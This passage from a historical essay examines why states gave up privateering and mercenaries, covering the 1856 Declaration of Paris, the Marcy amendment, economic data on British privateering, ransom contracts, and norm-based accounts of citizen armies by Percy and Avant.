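| Britain | Seizing enemy goods on neutral ships; privateers, which it hardly needed | Safety for its merchant fleet from the privateers of every other party |
| France | Seizing neutral goods on enemy ships; privateers, which it might want in a war with Britain | British acceptance that a neutral flag protects enemy goods |
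| Smaller trading states | Privateers, their cheapest weapon at sea | Protection for their trade when larger countries fought |
| United States | Its main weapon against Britain | Neutral rights it had sought since 1776 |

### Why the Americans valued privateers

The American navy was small because many Americans wanted it to be. Yeneroğlu and Budak (2024), in *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)*, trace the debate back to the 1790s. Merchants and shipowners in the northern ports wanted a fleet to protect their trade. Farmers in the interior expected to pay most of the taxes for it while merchants got most of the benefit, and feared that a strong fleet would lead to wars with the European powers. Opponents of a strong federal government saw a large navy as a step towards one. During the undeclared naval war with France of 1798–1800, Albert Gallatin argued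 that armed merchantmen had done far more than the navy to protect American shipping in the West Indies. Congress seriously debated reducing the navy even as war with Britain approached in 1812.

Privateers let the United States avoid this quarrel, since investors paid for them. In the War of Independence, privateers took prizes worth about $18 million, while the Continental Navy took about $6 million worth. In the War of 1812, privateers took over a thousand British ships and the navy took about 250. Many people in the ports owned or crewed privateers, and the public bought the captured coffee, rum and china at auction. Some earlier historians therefore called privateering a "war of the people", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Yes, Privateers Mattered* (2014).

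Privateers did little to protect American trade. Yeneroğlu and Budak report that the British captured 1,407 American ships in the War of 1812, and that their blockade cut American trade to about a tenth of its 1811 level. Private captains could not break a blockade and had no reason to try. Privateering was mainly useful as a threat, because British merchants and insurers remembered what it had cost them.

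### Marcy's proposal

Marcy replied to the Declaration on July 28, 1856, in a note to the French minister in Washington. He argued that a country with many warships could send some of them after enemy merchantmen and still have enough to fight the enemy's fleet, while a country with few needed them all for fighting and could attack enemy trade only with private ships. If both countries gave up privateers, the stronger one would go on capturing merchantmen and the weaker one would lose its only means of retaliating. Marcy compared privateers to the volunteers who filled out a small army in wartime, whom nobody had proposed to ban.

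Marcy also addressed the complaint that privateers fought for plunder. In a passage that Crawford quotes, he pointed out that naval officers and crews received prize money too, so a navy appealed to the same greed. He argued that governments that wanted to protect private property at sea should protect it from everyone. He proposed adding to the first rule that warships could not seize the private property of enemy citizens either, unless it was contraband. The United States would then accept all four rules.

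The proposal, soon known as the Marcy amendment, was logically consistent and very favorable to the United States. The Americans would have given up a weapon of uncertain value in exchange for the complete safety of their merchant fleet, one of the world's two largest. Britain would have lost its best means of hurting any country it could not invade.

Russia supported Marcy's proposal, and the merchants of Bremen, a German city-state that lived by shipping, campaigned for it. Hattendorf writes that the Bremen initiative nearly isolated Britain, which had itself planned to isolate Marcy. In July 1857, according to Hansard, a minister told the House of Commons that the Americans had been willing to accept everything agreed in Paris, with Marcy's proposal as their only condition. By then a new president, James Buchanan, had taken office and suspended the talks.

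The amendment failed because Britain would not accept it, and an immunity from capture that did not bind the largest navy was of little use. Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, praised a similar idea in a speech at Liverpool late in 1856, but in 1862 he told the Commons that giving up the capture of enemy merchant ships would be political suicide. Austria, Prussia and Italy did agree to spare each other's merchant ships in their war of 1866, and the United States and Italy put the principle into a treaty in 1871. But the Franco-Prussian War ended hopes for a general rule. The amendment remained American policy until the Hague conference of 1907, which did not adopt it either.

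### What changed as the American navy grew

Congress ordered the US Navy's first steel cruisers in 1883 and its first modern battleships in 1890. In 1898 the navy destroyed two Spanish squadrons, and by 1907 it was among the largest in the world. Meanwhile, the merchant fleet that would have supplied privateers shrank, and by 1900 American ships carried less than a tenth of the country's foreign trade.

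In *The De-privatization of American Warfare* (2007), the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo connects the end of American privateering with the first of these changes. In his account, privateers suited a government that wanted some power at sea without the taxes and permanent establishment that a large navy required. But private captains would do only what was profitable, which meant attacking trade. They would not hold a strait, escort an invasion force or seek out an enemy fleet. That hardly mattered to a country with modest aims abroad, but it made privateers unsuitable for the plans of American leaders of the 1890s, who wanted to project power overseas.

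Parrillo's argument fills a gap in Lemnitzer's. British pressure can explain why privateering became less useful to the Americans, but they did not yield to that pressure, and they refused the Declaration even after they no longer needed privateers. Crawford attributes the long refusal to the principle that warships should leave private property alone. The two explanations are compatible if the purpose of the refusal changed. In 1856 the United States was protecting its right to use privateers because it might need them. By 1907 it kept the unused right mainly to trade for the immunity of private property, and some Americans no longer wanted that immunity. The naval strategist Mahan argued that a country with a strong fleet should keep the power to seize enemy trade, as Britain had always done.

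### Why weaker states joined

Dozens of weaker states accepted abolition within a few years, which is hard to explain if it mainly served the strongest navy. Yeneroğlu and Budak find that the smaller European powers were undecided. They complained about privateers when they were neutral, but they also wanted the option of using them, because they had to pay for armies against their neighbors and could not afford large fleets in peacetime. When the Declaration required them to choose, they preferred neutral rights.

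Experience had given them good reasons. During the Seven Years' War, France opened its colonial trade to neutral Dutch ships because British warships had made it too dangerous for French ships. Britain answered with the Rule of 1756, which barred neutrals from taking up in wartime a trade that was closed to them in peace. Before Britain announced the rule in 1758, its privateers had brought 153 French ships and 35 neutral ones to the prize courts. That year they brought in 128 French ships and 130 neutral ones.

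Neutral states had also tried to defend their trade by force. In 1780 Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed the Armed Neutrality, a league that insisted that goods under neutral flags be safe from seizure, and Britain relaxed its practice. When Russia led a second league in 1800, Britain attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen the next year, and the league soon collapsed. In 1856 Britain offered by treaty most of what these states had failed to secure by force. A small state was far more likely to be neutral in a war between great powers than to fight one of them at sea, so giving up privateering in return for these protections was a good bargain, even if Britain had other motives.

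This explains the accessions without assuming that Britain forced anyone or that small states disapproved of privateering. It also means that the number of parties is poor evidence of what governments thought of privateering, because each party received something valuable for giving it up.

### Why France agreed

France had relied on privateers in its wars with Britain since the seventeenth century, and it would again have had the weaker fleet in another such war. By the logic of Marcy's note, France should have refused as well.

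But French privateers had been a disappointment in the Napoleonic Wars. Their lack of discipline caused quarrels with neutrals, British ships blockaded their ports, and neutral countries closed harbors to them. France had since rebuilt its navy, which could still lawfully capture enemy merchant ships. French strategists of the 1880s planned to raid British commerce with fast naval cruisers and torpedo boats.

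The new rules on neutral trade also helped France against Britain. Because neutral flags protected French goods, Danish or American ships could carry French trade in a war with Britain unless the British effectively blockaded the French coast. France also got Britain to abandon the Rule of 1756. In return for giving up private raiders that had served it badly, France gained a better chance of continuing to trade during a naval war. Alliance politics probably mattered as well, since Emperor Napoleon III wanted the congress to enhance his standing in Europe. Rivalry thus explains the French decision too, in the sense that France was bargaining for its own advantage, partly at Britain's expense.

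### Why Britain gave up so much

Some British observers thought their government had made a terrible bargain by letting the neutral flag protect enemy goods, because seizing those goods wherever it found them had been one of the Royal Navy's main ways of hurting a land power. Karl Marx made the same criticism in a Vienna newspaper in December 1861. In *The Washington Cabinet and the Western Powers*, he wrote that England had suspended its most formidable weapons against Russia during the war and then broken them in pieces when it ended, so that Russia, the supposed loser, received a concession. In April 1875 a Conservative member, Baillie Cochrane, brought a resolution on the Declaration before the Commons, which disposed of it by 261 votes to 36. The American minister in London, Schenck, warned his government in *General Schenck to Mr. Fish* that the vote did not show how opinion in Parliament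 really divided.

Lemnitzer argues that ministers knew the disadvantages and thought them worth accepting. Lingens (2016) summarizes the reasoning in a German review, *Wenn zwei sich streiten …*. The government overrode considerable resistance at home because it did not want to give Britain's competitors a reason to unite against it. Every earlier British war had annoyed neutrals, and the United States had gone to war in 1812 partly over British treatment of its shipping. In the worst case for Britain, a dispute about neutral cargoes would lead the Americans to join a European war and send out hundreds of privateers. Concessions on cargoes made such a war less likely, and abolishing privateering would make it less dangerous if it came.

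The concession also restricted Britain less than it appeared to. The Declaration left contraband undefined, and in the First World War Britain kept extending its list until, according to a British account that Yeneroğlu and Budak quote, it covered almost everything except ostrich feathers. No similar gap allowed privateering to return. The bargain therefore constrained strong navies far less than weak ones, though the diplomats of 1856 deserve no credit for foreseeing this.

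Lemnitzer's introduction, *Power, Law and the Declaration of Paris* (2014), distinguishes two meanings of "might makes right": powerful states may ignore rules, or they may write the rules as they please. The Declaration fits a weaker version of the second. Britain could shape the rule against privateers only by making concessions, and the country it most wanted to bind declined the offer.

### Objections to Lemnitzer's account

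Reviews were generally very favorable, and Hattendorf called the argument persuasive. The most serious disagreement comes from Maartje Abbenhuis, another historian of the period. Lingens reports that her *An Age of Neutrals* (2014) also treats 1856 as a turning point but puts more weight on economic reasons for Britain's change of mind. In her account, the great powers were often neutral between 1815 and 1914, and they protected neutral rights to keep wars small. A country that carried much of the world's trade and expected to stay out of most wars had an interest in safe neutral shipping.

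Abbenhuis's argument explains Britain's concession on neutral rights well but the ban on privateering less well. If Britain had wanted only secure neutral trade, it could have signed Marcy's 1854 treaty. It waited instead for an agreement that also abolished privateering. Lemnitzer's archival evidence of what ministers feared in early 1856 explains that choice. If Abbenhuis is right, though, part of what Britain conceded was a right it was already inclined to give up, so the deal was less of a sacrifice than Lemnitzer's account suggests.

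British naval supremacy alone also cannot explain the timing, because Britain had ruled the seas since the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, half a century before abolition. Part of the reason for the delay is that the major powers fought no war with one another between 1815 and the Crimean War, so there was no occasion to abolish privateering. The growth of American shipping explains the rest. In 1815 British leaders had just seen their blockade nearly close the American coast, but by the 1850s the American merchant fleet was about as large as their own.

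Lemnitzer's claim that the British move succeeded is also open to question. The United States never joined, and its threat to use privateers in 1863 suggests that American leaders thought privateering still worked. Lemnitzer could answer that Britain did not need an American signature if privateers had no ports in which to sell their prizes. Nobody ever tested this, because Britain and the United States did not fight again.

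Great-power rivalry explains the abolition of privateering much better than it explains the rest of the state monopoly on external violence. Foreign regiments and armed companies did not give weaker rivals a cheap way to attack British trade, so Britain had no comparable reason to seek a treaty against them.

The rivalry account also depends on privateers still being dangerous in 1856. Steam warships could run down a sailing raider in a calm, and if privateering was already dying, Britain made concessions to end a practice that would soon have ended anyway. Lemnitzer notes that most merchant ships were still sailing vessels even as navies switched rapidly to steam. Raiders still had plenty of targets, but it was becoming doubtful that they could capture them and escape at a profit.

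## The explanation from trade, cost and naval change

By 1856 neither Britain nor the United States had sent out a privateer for about forty years. Several economists and historians think privateering had failed for reasons that had little to do with diplomacy. Even without a law against it, merchants would stop investing if cruises became less profitable or if the same ships and sailors could earn more by carrying cargo. Governments might also come to want a fleet to do things that private captains would not.

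### What British merchants did between 1689 and 1815

The fullest evidence comes from Britain. Hillmann and Gathmann (2010), in *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*, took every tenth entry from the Admiralty's records of letters of marque, a sample of 2,483. Each entry lists the ship's name, captain, owners, tonnage, crew and guns. They matched the entries to the prize court's judgments to count the prizes each ship took, and collected values for 1,080 prizes from appraisals, appeals and accounts of sales. They used yearly figures for British and French foreign trade to measure what merchants could earn from trade instead of privateering. They also followed individual merchants over time in Bristol, which was second only to London in privateering.

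The 2,483 records described as cruises are commissions, which only permitted a ship to raid. Some ships may never have left port, and others may have made several voyages on one commission. Most of the ships were armed merchant vessels that carried cargo and took a prize if they happened to meet one.

The table gives their figures for all commissioned ships. The last column is prizes per ship multiplied by the median value of a prize, in 1700 prices.

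| War years | Ships commissioned | As a share of the merchant fleet | Prizes per ship | Expected prize money per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1689–1697 | 406 | 18% | 1.26 | £499 |
| 1702–1713 | 1,343 | 41% | 0.88 | £229 |
| 1739–1748 | 1,191 | 17% | 0.34 | £1,859 |
| 1756–1763 | 1,679 | 23% | 0.23 | £2,769 |
| 1775–1783 | 2,676 | 36% | 0.49 | £3,644 |
| 1793–1802 | 1,795 | 18% | 0.12 | £278 |
| 1803–1815 | 1,810 | 9% | 0.10 | £282 |

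Merchants commissioned about 300 ships a year in the war of 1775–1783 and about 140 a year in the war of 1803–1815, although the merchant fleet had more than doubled. Ships sent out only to raid declined fastest, falling from 30 percent of commissioned ships to under 10 percent.

Low prize money alone cannot explain the decline in privateering. A privateer could expect to earn as little in 1702–1713 as in 1803–1815, yet in the earlier war merchants commissioned ships equal to 41 percent of the fleet. Hillmann and Gathmann argue that by the later war merchants had a much better alternative in trade. Britain's share of the combined foreign trade of Britain and France rose from about 45 percent in the early 1780s to over 80 percent by the end of the century, because British trade had boomed while the Revolution and the loss of colonies had ruined French trade. British merchants therefore had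 fewer French ships to capture and more cargo of their own to carry.

Shipowners could switch easily between privateering and trade. According to Leeson and Nowrasteh's *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?*, most private warships were converted merchant ships, and owners could turn them back into trading ships by changing the sails or removing a few guns.

The Bristol records show merchants making this choice. Of the 96 leading merchants trading before 1780, 80 also invested in privateers, compared with 9 of the 15 who started later. Of the 89 who invested, 60 gave up privateering while continuing to trade. However, 37 of 77 leading merchants moved the other way, from trade to privateering. Among Bristol's slave traders, only 32 of 366 made that move.

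### How much of the decline trade explains

Hillmann and Gathmann estimated the effect of trade with a regression that related the yearly number of privateers in the sample to British trade, French trade, the size of the British and enemy navies, the share of the year Britain spent at war, the previous year's number of privateers and a long-run trend. When British trade was one standard deviation (about £38 million) higher, merchants took out about 17 fewer licenses a year, a drop equal to 47 percent of the wartime average. More French trade was associated with more British privateers, and each additional Royal Navy ship was associated with about 0.25 fewer.

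The October 2010 draft gives inconsistent figures for the causes of the decline. Its introduction attributes more than 60 percent to trade and lower gains from raiding, while its results section attributes 54 percent to trade and 16 percent to the growth of the navy.

The percentages look unreliable. Hillmann and Gathmann multiply each estimate by the change in trade, get 34 for British trade and 19 for French trade, and treat these numbers as percentages. But the estimates are in ships, and Hillmann and Gathmann treat them that way when they calculate the 47 percent. Read as ships, the estimates imply that trade reduced the number of privateers by 54, but Hillmann and Gathmann put the actual decline at 40, from 80 to 40. Either the estimates are too large or something else was encouraging privateers. On either reading, the estimated effect of trade is still more than three times that of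 the navy.

Some of the regression's estimated effect of trade was due to the Royal Navy, whose warships helped cut France off from its colonies and made British trade safer. The researchers accept part of this. They find that between 1784 and 1815, ten more Royal Navy ships reduced a British slave ship's risk of capture by 6.3 percent.

The regression also covers 121 years, only about half of them years of war. Trade usually recovered in peacetime, when nobody could get a commission, and controlling for the share of each year at war may not fully remove that effect. The prize values come from surviving records, and most prizes condemned in colonial courts are missing. Above all, the study covers only Britain and stops in 1815.

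The navy's share of seamen fell between the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic War, which is evidence against the explanation that privateering declined because the navy took the sailors privateers needed. The navy had about twice as many men as merchant ships and privateers combined in the first war, but only slightly more in the second.

### What a government could buy with prize money

Governments had their own reasons to lose interest in privateering. Tabarrok treats it as piecework, which pays a worker a set amount for each item. Piecework suits tasks whose results an employer can count, and a prize court could count captured ships. Merchantmen that got home because an escort was near, or invasions that an enemy decided not to try, are much harder to count. A government could offer a bounty for each such task, but it would have to keep changing the rates as the war changed, whereas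 it could simply order a naval captain to guard a convoy.

In *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic*, Nicholas Ross applies this reasoning to three American conflicts. Private captains attacked only merchant ships, and only when it was profitable, so their usefulness depended on what the enemy had at sea.

The North African states whose raiders seized American ships in the 1790s had few merchant ships for privateers to capture, so Congress authorized six warships in 1794. Congress authorized privateers during the undeclared war with France, but they took no French ships because the British had already cleared most French ships from the sea. In 1812 the United States had 16 warships, too few to match Britain's 98 in the Americas and 555 elsewhere. But Britain also had over 20,000 merchant ships, and investors were eager to send out privateers against them. Estimates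 of British losses run from 6.3 to 25.8 percent of merchant tonnage, and Ross thinks the lower figure more likely.

Investors also responded to their chances of success during the war. Baltimore's owners took out the most commissions in July 1812, before British merchant ships began taking precautions, and applications rose each winter, when storms made the British blockade harder to maintain. In a sample of 1,444 prizes, the number taken each month fell from 1812 to 1814 and rose again in 1815. By then some neutral European ports were admitting American prizes, and Britain had reduced its navy after Napoleon's first defeat.

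Naval officers sometimes disobeyed orders too, since they received prize money and wanted glory. The commander of the USS *Argus* had orders to destroy the ships he captured but tried to send some home. This left him short of men, and the British took his ship. Orders and wages gave governments more control over captains than prize money did, but not complete control.

### Ransom contracts

A surviving contract shows the terms on which a captor might ransom a ship instead of sending her to court. In October 1711 the *Ambuscade*, a Bristol privateer, stopped the French ship *Saint Nicolas*, which was carrying nine thousand fish, forty hogsheads of salt and some oil. The two captains signed a contract that let her go on to Nantes for about £950, payable in London. She had seventy days to get there. Two of her men went with the privateer as hostages until the owners paid, with 3 shillings and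 4 pence a day for their keep.

Leeson and Nowrasteh explain how both sides could rely on ransom contracts. The merchant captain was safe from other privateers of the same country, because its courts would not award them a ship that had already been ransomed. If the ship's owners refused to pay, the hostage had a legal claim against them. John Munden, an English captain held in Saint-Malo, sued in 1698 and forced the owners of his ship to pay the £170 he had promised.

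Ransom contracts were common but never the usual outcome of a capture. Foreign privateers captured 3,386 British merchant ships between 1776 and 1783 and ransomed 507 of them, about 15 percent. French privateers ransomed almost 30 percent of their captures in the War of the Spanish Succession.

Ransoming benefited privateers and their victims, but it let captured ships continue the enemy trade that governments had licensed privateers to damage. France restricted ransoms in 1756 and banned them in 1782. Britain also banned them, but the dates are disputed. Hillmann and Gathmann say that Britain had outlawed ransoming by the war of 1775–1783, when privateering was at its height, so the ban cannot have caused the later slump. According to Leeson and Nowrasteh, Britain forbade its merchant ships to pay ransom in 1782 but did not forbid its privateers to accept it until 1793, the year the slump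 begins in the table. Even if Leeson and Nowrasteh are right, the ban was probably a minor cause, because ransoms made up less than a third of captures, while prizes per ship fell by three-quarters.

### Taxes, steam and armor

Until the mid-seventeenth century, governments often hired merchant ships to fight in their fleets. Ross reports that this ended in the 1660s, when purpose-built warships had become too strong for converted merchant ships. From then on, private ships could raid trade but could not fight in major battles.

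Only a state with steady revenue can keep a large navy in peacetime. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could raise up to about a fifth of national income in taxes and borrow on good terms. France found it harder to borrow, and Mabee links this difficulty to its greater dependence on raiding from the 1690s, sometimes using royal warships lent to private investors. The United States relied mainly on import duties, which fell in wartime, when it most needed money.

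Britain's income tax, which had lapsed after the Napoleonic Wars, returned in 1842 and has continued ever since. By 1856 the British government could pay for a large permanent fleet.

Steam made raiding more expensive. A sailing privateer needed no fuel and could stay out for months. A steamer needed engineers and regular supplies of coal, which neutral governments could ration. In January 1862 Britain limited warships of both sides in the American Civil War to enough coal to reach their nearest home port, and made them wait three months before asking for more. Steam raiders also required more capital. The Confederate cruiser *Alabama*, which had both sails and an engine, cost £47,500, or about $230,000, nearly six times what investors paid to outfit a privateer in 1812.

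Armor raised the cost of a battle fleet far more than the cost of raiding. The *Warrior*, Britain's first seagoing armored warship, cost about £377,000. No merchant would have paid for such a ship, because it had no use in trade after a war. But raiders did not need to fight armored ships, only to escape faster ones. The dates also rule out armor as a cause of the Declaration of Paris in 1856. The French first used armored floating batteries in battle in October 1855, and the *Warrior* entered service in 1861. Armor helps explain why private warships did not return after the Declaration.

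### Mabee's criticism of Thomson

Mabee's criticism of Thomson links trade and naval power. She acknowledges in a note that her book deals only indirectly with the growth of a capitalist world economy, and he thinks this distorts her account. Under mercantilism, the dominant economic doctrine of the seventeenth century, governments assumed that world trade was limited and that one country could gain only at another's expense, so capturing a rival's merchant ships was a form of economic policy. Merchants also had to protect their own cargoes, so it was normal for merchant ships to be armed.

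In Mabee's account, as Britain's Atlantic trade grew, pirates who had once mainly hurt Spain and France began to hurt British merchants. The navy took over protecting merchant ships, and merchants accepted taxes and regulation in return. By the eighteenth century, secure trade was worth more to Britain than plunder.

His account fits the suppression of Atlantic piracy after 1713 well. It fits privateering less well, because he concentrates on the years from 1650 to 1750 and British privateering peaked a generation later. He cites a 1707 act on protecting convoys as a sign of the new priorities, but for decades Britain protected trade and promoted privateering at the same time. In 1708, for example, the government gave up its own share of prizes to encourage privateers.

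Mercantilism in Britain ended much closer to the Declaration of Paris. In 1849 Parliament repealed most of the Navigation Acts, which had reserved much of Britain's trade for British ships. But free trade does not explain which countries gave up privateering. France signed the declaration in 1856 although it still had high tariffs, and the United States refused even though it had recently cut its tariffs.

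### Why bargain over a dying practice?

In 1856 Britain gave up its claimed right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships in order to abolish privateering, and the United States refused the bargain. Both decisions are hard to explain if merchants had already lost interest in privateering by 1815.

Hillmann and Gathmann's results suggest an answer, although they do not state it. British merchants stopped raiding because their trade was large and the enemy's was small. An American merchant in a war with Britain would have been in the opposite position, with his cargo ships blockaded in port and thousands of British merchant ships at sea. The growth of British trade therefore discouraged British privateers but gave other countries' privateers more ships to capture. British ministers could worry about American privateers even if they knew that few British merchants wanted a letter of marque.

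An unprofitable business can also recover, as American privateering did in 1815. In 1856 nobody knew how well privateers would do against steam warships, so ministers had to use the last war to judge the danger.

The American Civil War suggests they may have overestimated it. Confederate investors sent out privateers in 1861 but soon found they could earn more by running cotton and supplies through the Union blockade, a choice like the one Bristol merchants had made. But the Confederacy had few ships and sailors, and neutral ports were closed to its prizes. New York and Baltimore had far more ships and sailors in the 1850s, so the Confederate failure is weak evidence of what American privateers could have done to Britain.

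Falling profits also could not have produced a legal rule, because a government keeps the power to issue commissions even when merchants stop applying for them.

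## The explanation from norms and citizenship

A government can stop using a power and still want to keep it, as the United States did with letters of marque. Some political scientists think governments gave up private force because of changing norms, which are shared beliefs about how people or governments ought to behave. In their view, people came to see private force as wrong and to expect citizens to fight for their own country. These scholars developed the explanation mainly for soldiers, and it fits ships and trading companies less well.

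### An old dislike and a weak law

In *Mercenaries*, a history from medieval Europe to the Iraq war, Percy (2007) identifies two moral objections to hired soldiers, that they use force outside legitimate control and that they fight for money instead of a common good. According to the book's description on the textbook site SlugBooks, Percy argues that these objections drove independent mercenaries out of medieval Europe, and that the nineteenth-century change to citizen armies makes no sense without them.

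If the dislike of mercenaries was so old and so strong, why did foreigners make up two-thirds of Prussia's army in 1743? Percy's distinction between objections to mercenaries' lack of control and objections to their motives helps explain this. A Hessian regiment in British pay was hardly an independent force, since a prince controlled it and had lent it to a king. Many of its men had not chosen to fight in the war, for money or any other reason. Eighteenth-century rulers had met the objection about control, and the objection about motive became pressing only when people began to expect soldiers to care about the cause. Wallenstein is harder to reconcile with this account, because he was negotiating with the enemy on his own behalf in the 1630s, long after independent mercenaries had supposedly disappeared.

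The modern treaties on mercenaries, drafted by governments in the 1970s and 1980s, have so many loopholes that they are almost unusable. In an article of the same year, also called *Mercenaries*, Percy asks how a strong norm could produce such weak law. Percy considers four other explanations: that governments cared too little to write good rules, that they left the loopholes on purpose, that the African states that wanted the rules could not interest the powerful Western ones, and that delegates settled for the little they could all accept.

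She rejects these because of what the delegates said while drafting. In the abstract of a lecture for the University of Alberta's *Subaltern Voices Series* (2007), she argues that the records show governments knew exactly what they objected to and tried to write it into law. The legal site Völkerrechtsblog likewise reports that no state at the 1974–1977 negotiations opposed condemning mercenaries, and that the difficulty was defining them.

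Delegates objected to foreigners who fought for money, such as a pilot who flies for a rebel army at ten times the local wage. Banning all foreigners from fighting would also have covered volunteers who joined out of conviction, whom many governments admired, so delegates made motive part of the definition of a mercenary. A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the pilot was thinking, and the pilot can say that he believed in the rebels' cause. A looser definition would have been easier to enforce, but it would have condemned the wrong people, and Percy thinks delegates were too committed to the norm to accept that. During the 1980s, many governments also wanted to protect the existing rules on when a state is responsible for the acts of private people, and the dispute delayed a United Nations convention until events had overtaken it.

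Her argument about the drafting is persuasive, but it concerns the 1970s and 1980s, and diplomats then could condemn mercenaries strongly even if ministers in 1815 had not. Liu and Kinsey (2018), in *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm*, examined documents from the period between the Napoleonic Wars and 1840, from the Crimean War and from the wars of decolonization. They found policymakers broadly indifferent to mercenaries in all three, and they attribute the restrictions to the principles of neutrality, freedom of movement and self-determination.

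The 1854 British debate over hiring foreigners for the Crimean War supports them. Opponents said that recruiting abroad would annoy other governments, make Britain look desperate, attract the dregs of foreign societies and lower the morale of British troops. These objections were mostly practical, and the bill passed anyway. Fotherby (2009) suggests that a norm against using mercenaries may not have been firmly established until the beginning of the twentieth century.

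### France, Prussia and Britain

In *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000), Avant asks why some states adopted citizen armies much earlier than others. She counts both volunteers and conscripts as citizen soldiers if they fight for their own country. The Enlightenment idea that sovereignty rests with the people, who therefore have a duty to defend it, was available throughout Europe, and growing populations pushed every government towards larger armies. Because the three countries she compares all faced these pressures, she looks for what differed between them.

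She finds that reform happened only when a military failure had discredited the existing army and the country's leaders were divided over military questions or indifferent to them.

| Country and period | Recent military failure | Ruling groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, before and during the Revolution | Seven Years' War | Divided | Reform |
| Prussia, before 1806 | None | Divided | Plans, but no reform |
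| Prussia, after 1806 | Jena and Auerstedt | Divided | Reform |
| Britain, after 1783 | American Revolution | United | Little reform |
| Britain, after 1815 | None | United | No reform |
| Britain, in the 1870s | Crimean War and Indian rebellion | Divided | Reform |

France began to change its army before the Revolution. Officers who had served in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) persuaded the government to enlist men for fixed terms, stop selling commissions, standardize the artillery and organize the army into divisions. The nobility included old families, newly rich financiers and landlords, who agreed on little except that nobles should keep the officers' posts. They blocked reforms that threatened those posts and allowed the rest.

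The revolutionaries removed that obstacle. They wanted an army of citizens because it matched their idea of sovereignty and they needed a force to use against the old regime. Too few men volunteered, so they turned to conscription. From 1793 they could call up unmarried men between eighteen and twenty-five, who for a time could not send substitutes. By early 1795 French armies controlled Belgium, the Dutch Republic and German territory west of the Rhine.

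Avant doubts that patriotic spirit explains these victories. She follows the historian T. C. W. Blanning, who points out that the armies of the old regimes also fought bravely. In his account, the French government was too poor to supply its troops, so they took what they needed from civilians, often at gunpoint, and moved faster without a supply train. Napoleon also used troops from the Netherlands, Westphalia and Naples. But the revolutionaries, and later Napoleon, owed their position to the army and had good reason to say that free citizens had won.

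Some Prussian officers, of whom Gerhard von Scharnhorst became the most prominent, had similar ideas before 1806 but little influence. The army had done well in the last big war, and its captains preferred foreigners, whom they kept under arms while sending native conscripts home on leave. Then, on October 14, 1806, the French defeated Prussia in two battles, at Jena and Auerstedt, and the state nearly collapsed.

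Prussian officers disagreed about the reason for the defeat. Conservatives blamed incompetent commanders and wanted a more professional army. Reformers pointed out that ordinary Prussians had quickly distanced themselves from the army and the government afterward, and concluded that people would fight for the state only if they had a place in it. The king had lost confidence in his conservative advisers and put reformers on the commission that investigated the defeat. The reformers allied with officials who wanted to abolish serfdom and set up local self-government. In 1813, when Prussia rose against Napoleon, it stopped recruiting foreigners and made all men liable for service.

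The reformers had argued that men who owed military service should also have a share in politics. The king agreed with them only while the danger lasted, and by 1819 he had turned against them. Prussia kept universal service but dropped most of the political rights that were supposed to justify it. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation from citizenship, in which people fought because they had become citizens.

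Britain had also suffered a recent defeat, in America, but its leaders agreed about the army. Parliament and the officers thought that officers should be gentlemen who bought their commissions, since men with property were unlikely to help a king seize power. Members of Parliament also distrusted any mass army because they remembered how Oliver Cromwell's army had dominated politics after the Civil War. When Britain needed more soldiers, it hired foreigners.

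The embarrassments of the Crimean War and the Indian rebellion weakened that agreement, and Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 gave reformers a model. Edward Cardwell, the war secretary, removed the remaining royal control over the army, so Parliament no longer had to fear it, and then abolished the purchase of commissions. He also introduced short enlistments, which he hoped would build a reserve of trained men and make foreign troops unnecessary. By then British reformers agreed on copying Prussia and disagreed only about how much to copy.

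Avant's two conditions sort all six cases perfectly, but she had some freedom in deciding what counted as a failure, which makes the fit less convincing. Her table counts the Crimean War and the Indian rebellion as shocks, although Britain was on the winning side in the first and suppressed the second, so neither was a defeat like Jena. Her account of Prussia is stronger because it rests on what officers argued at the time.

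Avant also uses the Prussian case to dispute Thomson's view that mercenaries disappeared because governments, worried about neutrality, stopped their subjects from serving abroad. If Thomson were right, rulers should have tried to hire foreigners and failed, but Avant finds little sign of that. France and Prussia restricted foreign recruitment before they restricted their own subjects' service abroad. Britain fits her argument less well, because its first foreign enlistment law came half a century before the Cardwell reforms.

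### The army that Prussia did not choose

According to Avant, a nineteenth-century government could have won wars without a citizen army by keeping a small, well-trained, well-supplied army and continuing to hire foreigners for it. In 1806 generals found it hard to control more than 50,000 men with the communications they had, and a small army was cheaper to train. Many Prussian military writers recommended a small army.

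Her best evidence is the battle of Auerstedt, where about 26,000 French beat about 48,000 Prussians (50,000 by another estimate). The French therefore cannot have won there through a mass army. At Jena, however, they did have the larger force.

Avant argues that the Prussians lost because they were badly led. A reformer could instead say that the French must have had better men, since they won while outnumbered almost two to one. But the Prussian commander, the Duke of Brunswick, spent the time before the battles arguing over his cautious plan, several princes insisted on separate commands, and the king knew little about where the French were because he thought it beneath him to use spies. New generals and better intelligence would have been a sensible response to those failures.

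Prussia's success in 1813 is also weak evidence for citizen soldiers. Its militia numbered only about 20,000 and was poorly trained, its regular army of about 65,000 was not much larger than in 1806, and the king had by then adopted some of the conservatives' proposals. Britain beat the French in Spain and Portugal with an army of the older kind. In October 1810 the Duke of Wellington had 41,000 British and German soldiers, and he doubled his force by adding Portuguese regulars without lowering its quality.

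So a professional army with foreign troops was workable in 1806, but it is less certain that it would have remained so. Prussia won the wars of 1866 and 1870 partly because it could call up so many trained reservists, and a small professional army would have struggled against them. Avant herself says that nobody can know what would have happened if the Prussians had drawn a different lesson.

The Prussian reformers joined mass armies with the recruitment of citizens, but the two have since separated. Childs (2011) notes in *Barracks and Conscription* that small professional forces have gradually replaced mass armies since 1991 because they are more cost-effective. Most governments that made this change still recruited mainly their own citizens. The preference for citizens has largely survived the weakening of the military case for mass armies, as one would expect if it had become a norm.

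### Fitzsimmons on usefulness

Percy gives priority to moral objections and Avant to domestic politics. Fitzsimmons (2009), in *A Rational-constructivist Explanation for the Evolution and Decline of the Norm*, tries to combine norms with interests. He argues that governments adopt a norm about warfare when someone convinces them it is useful, and later forget the reasons.

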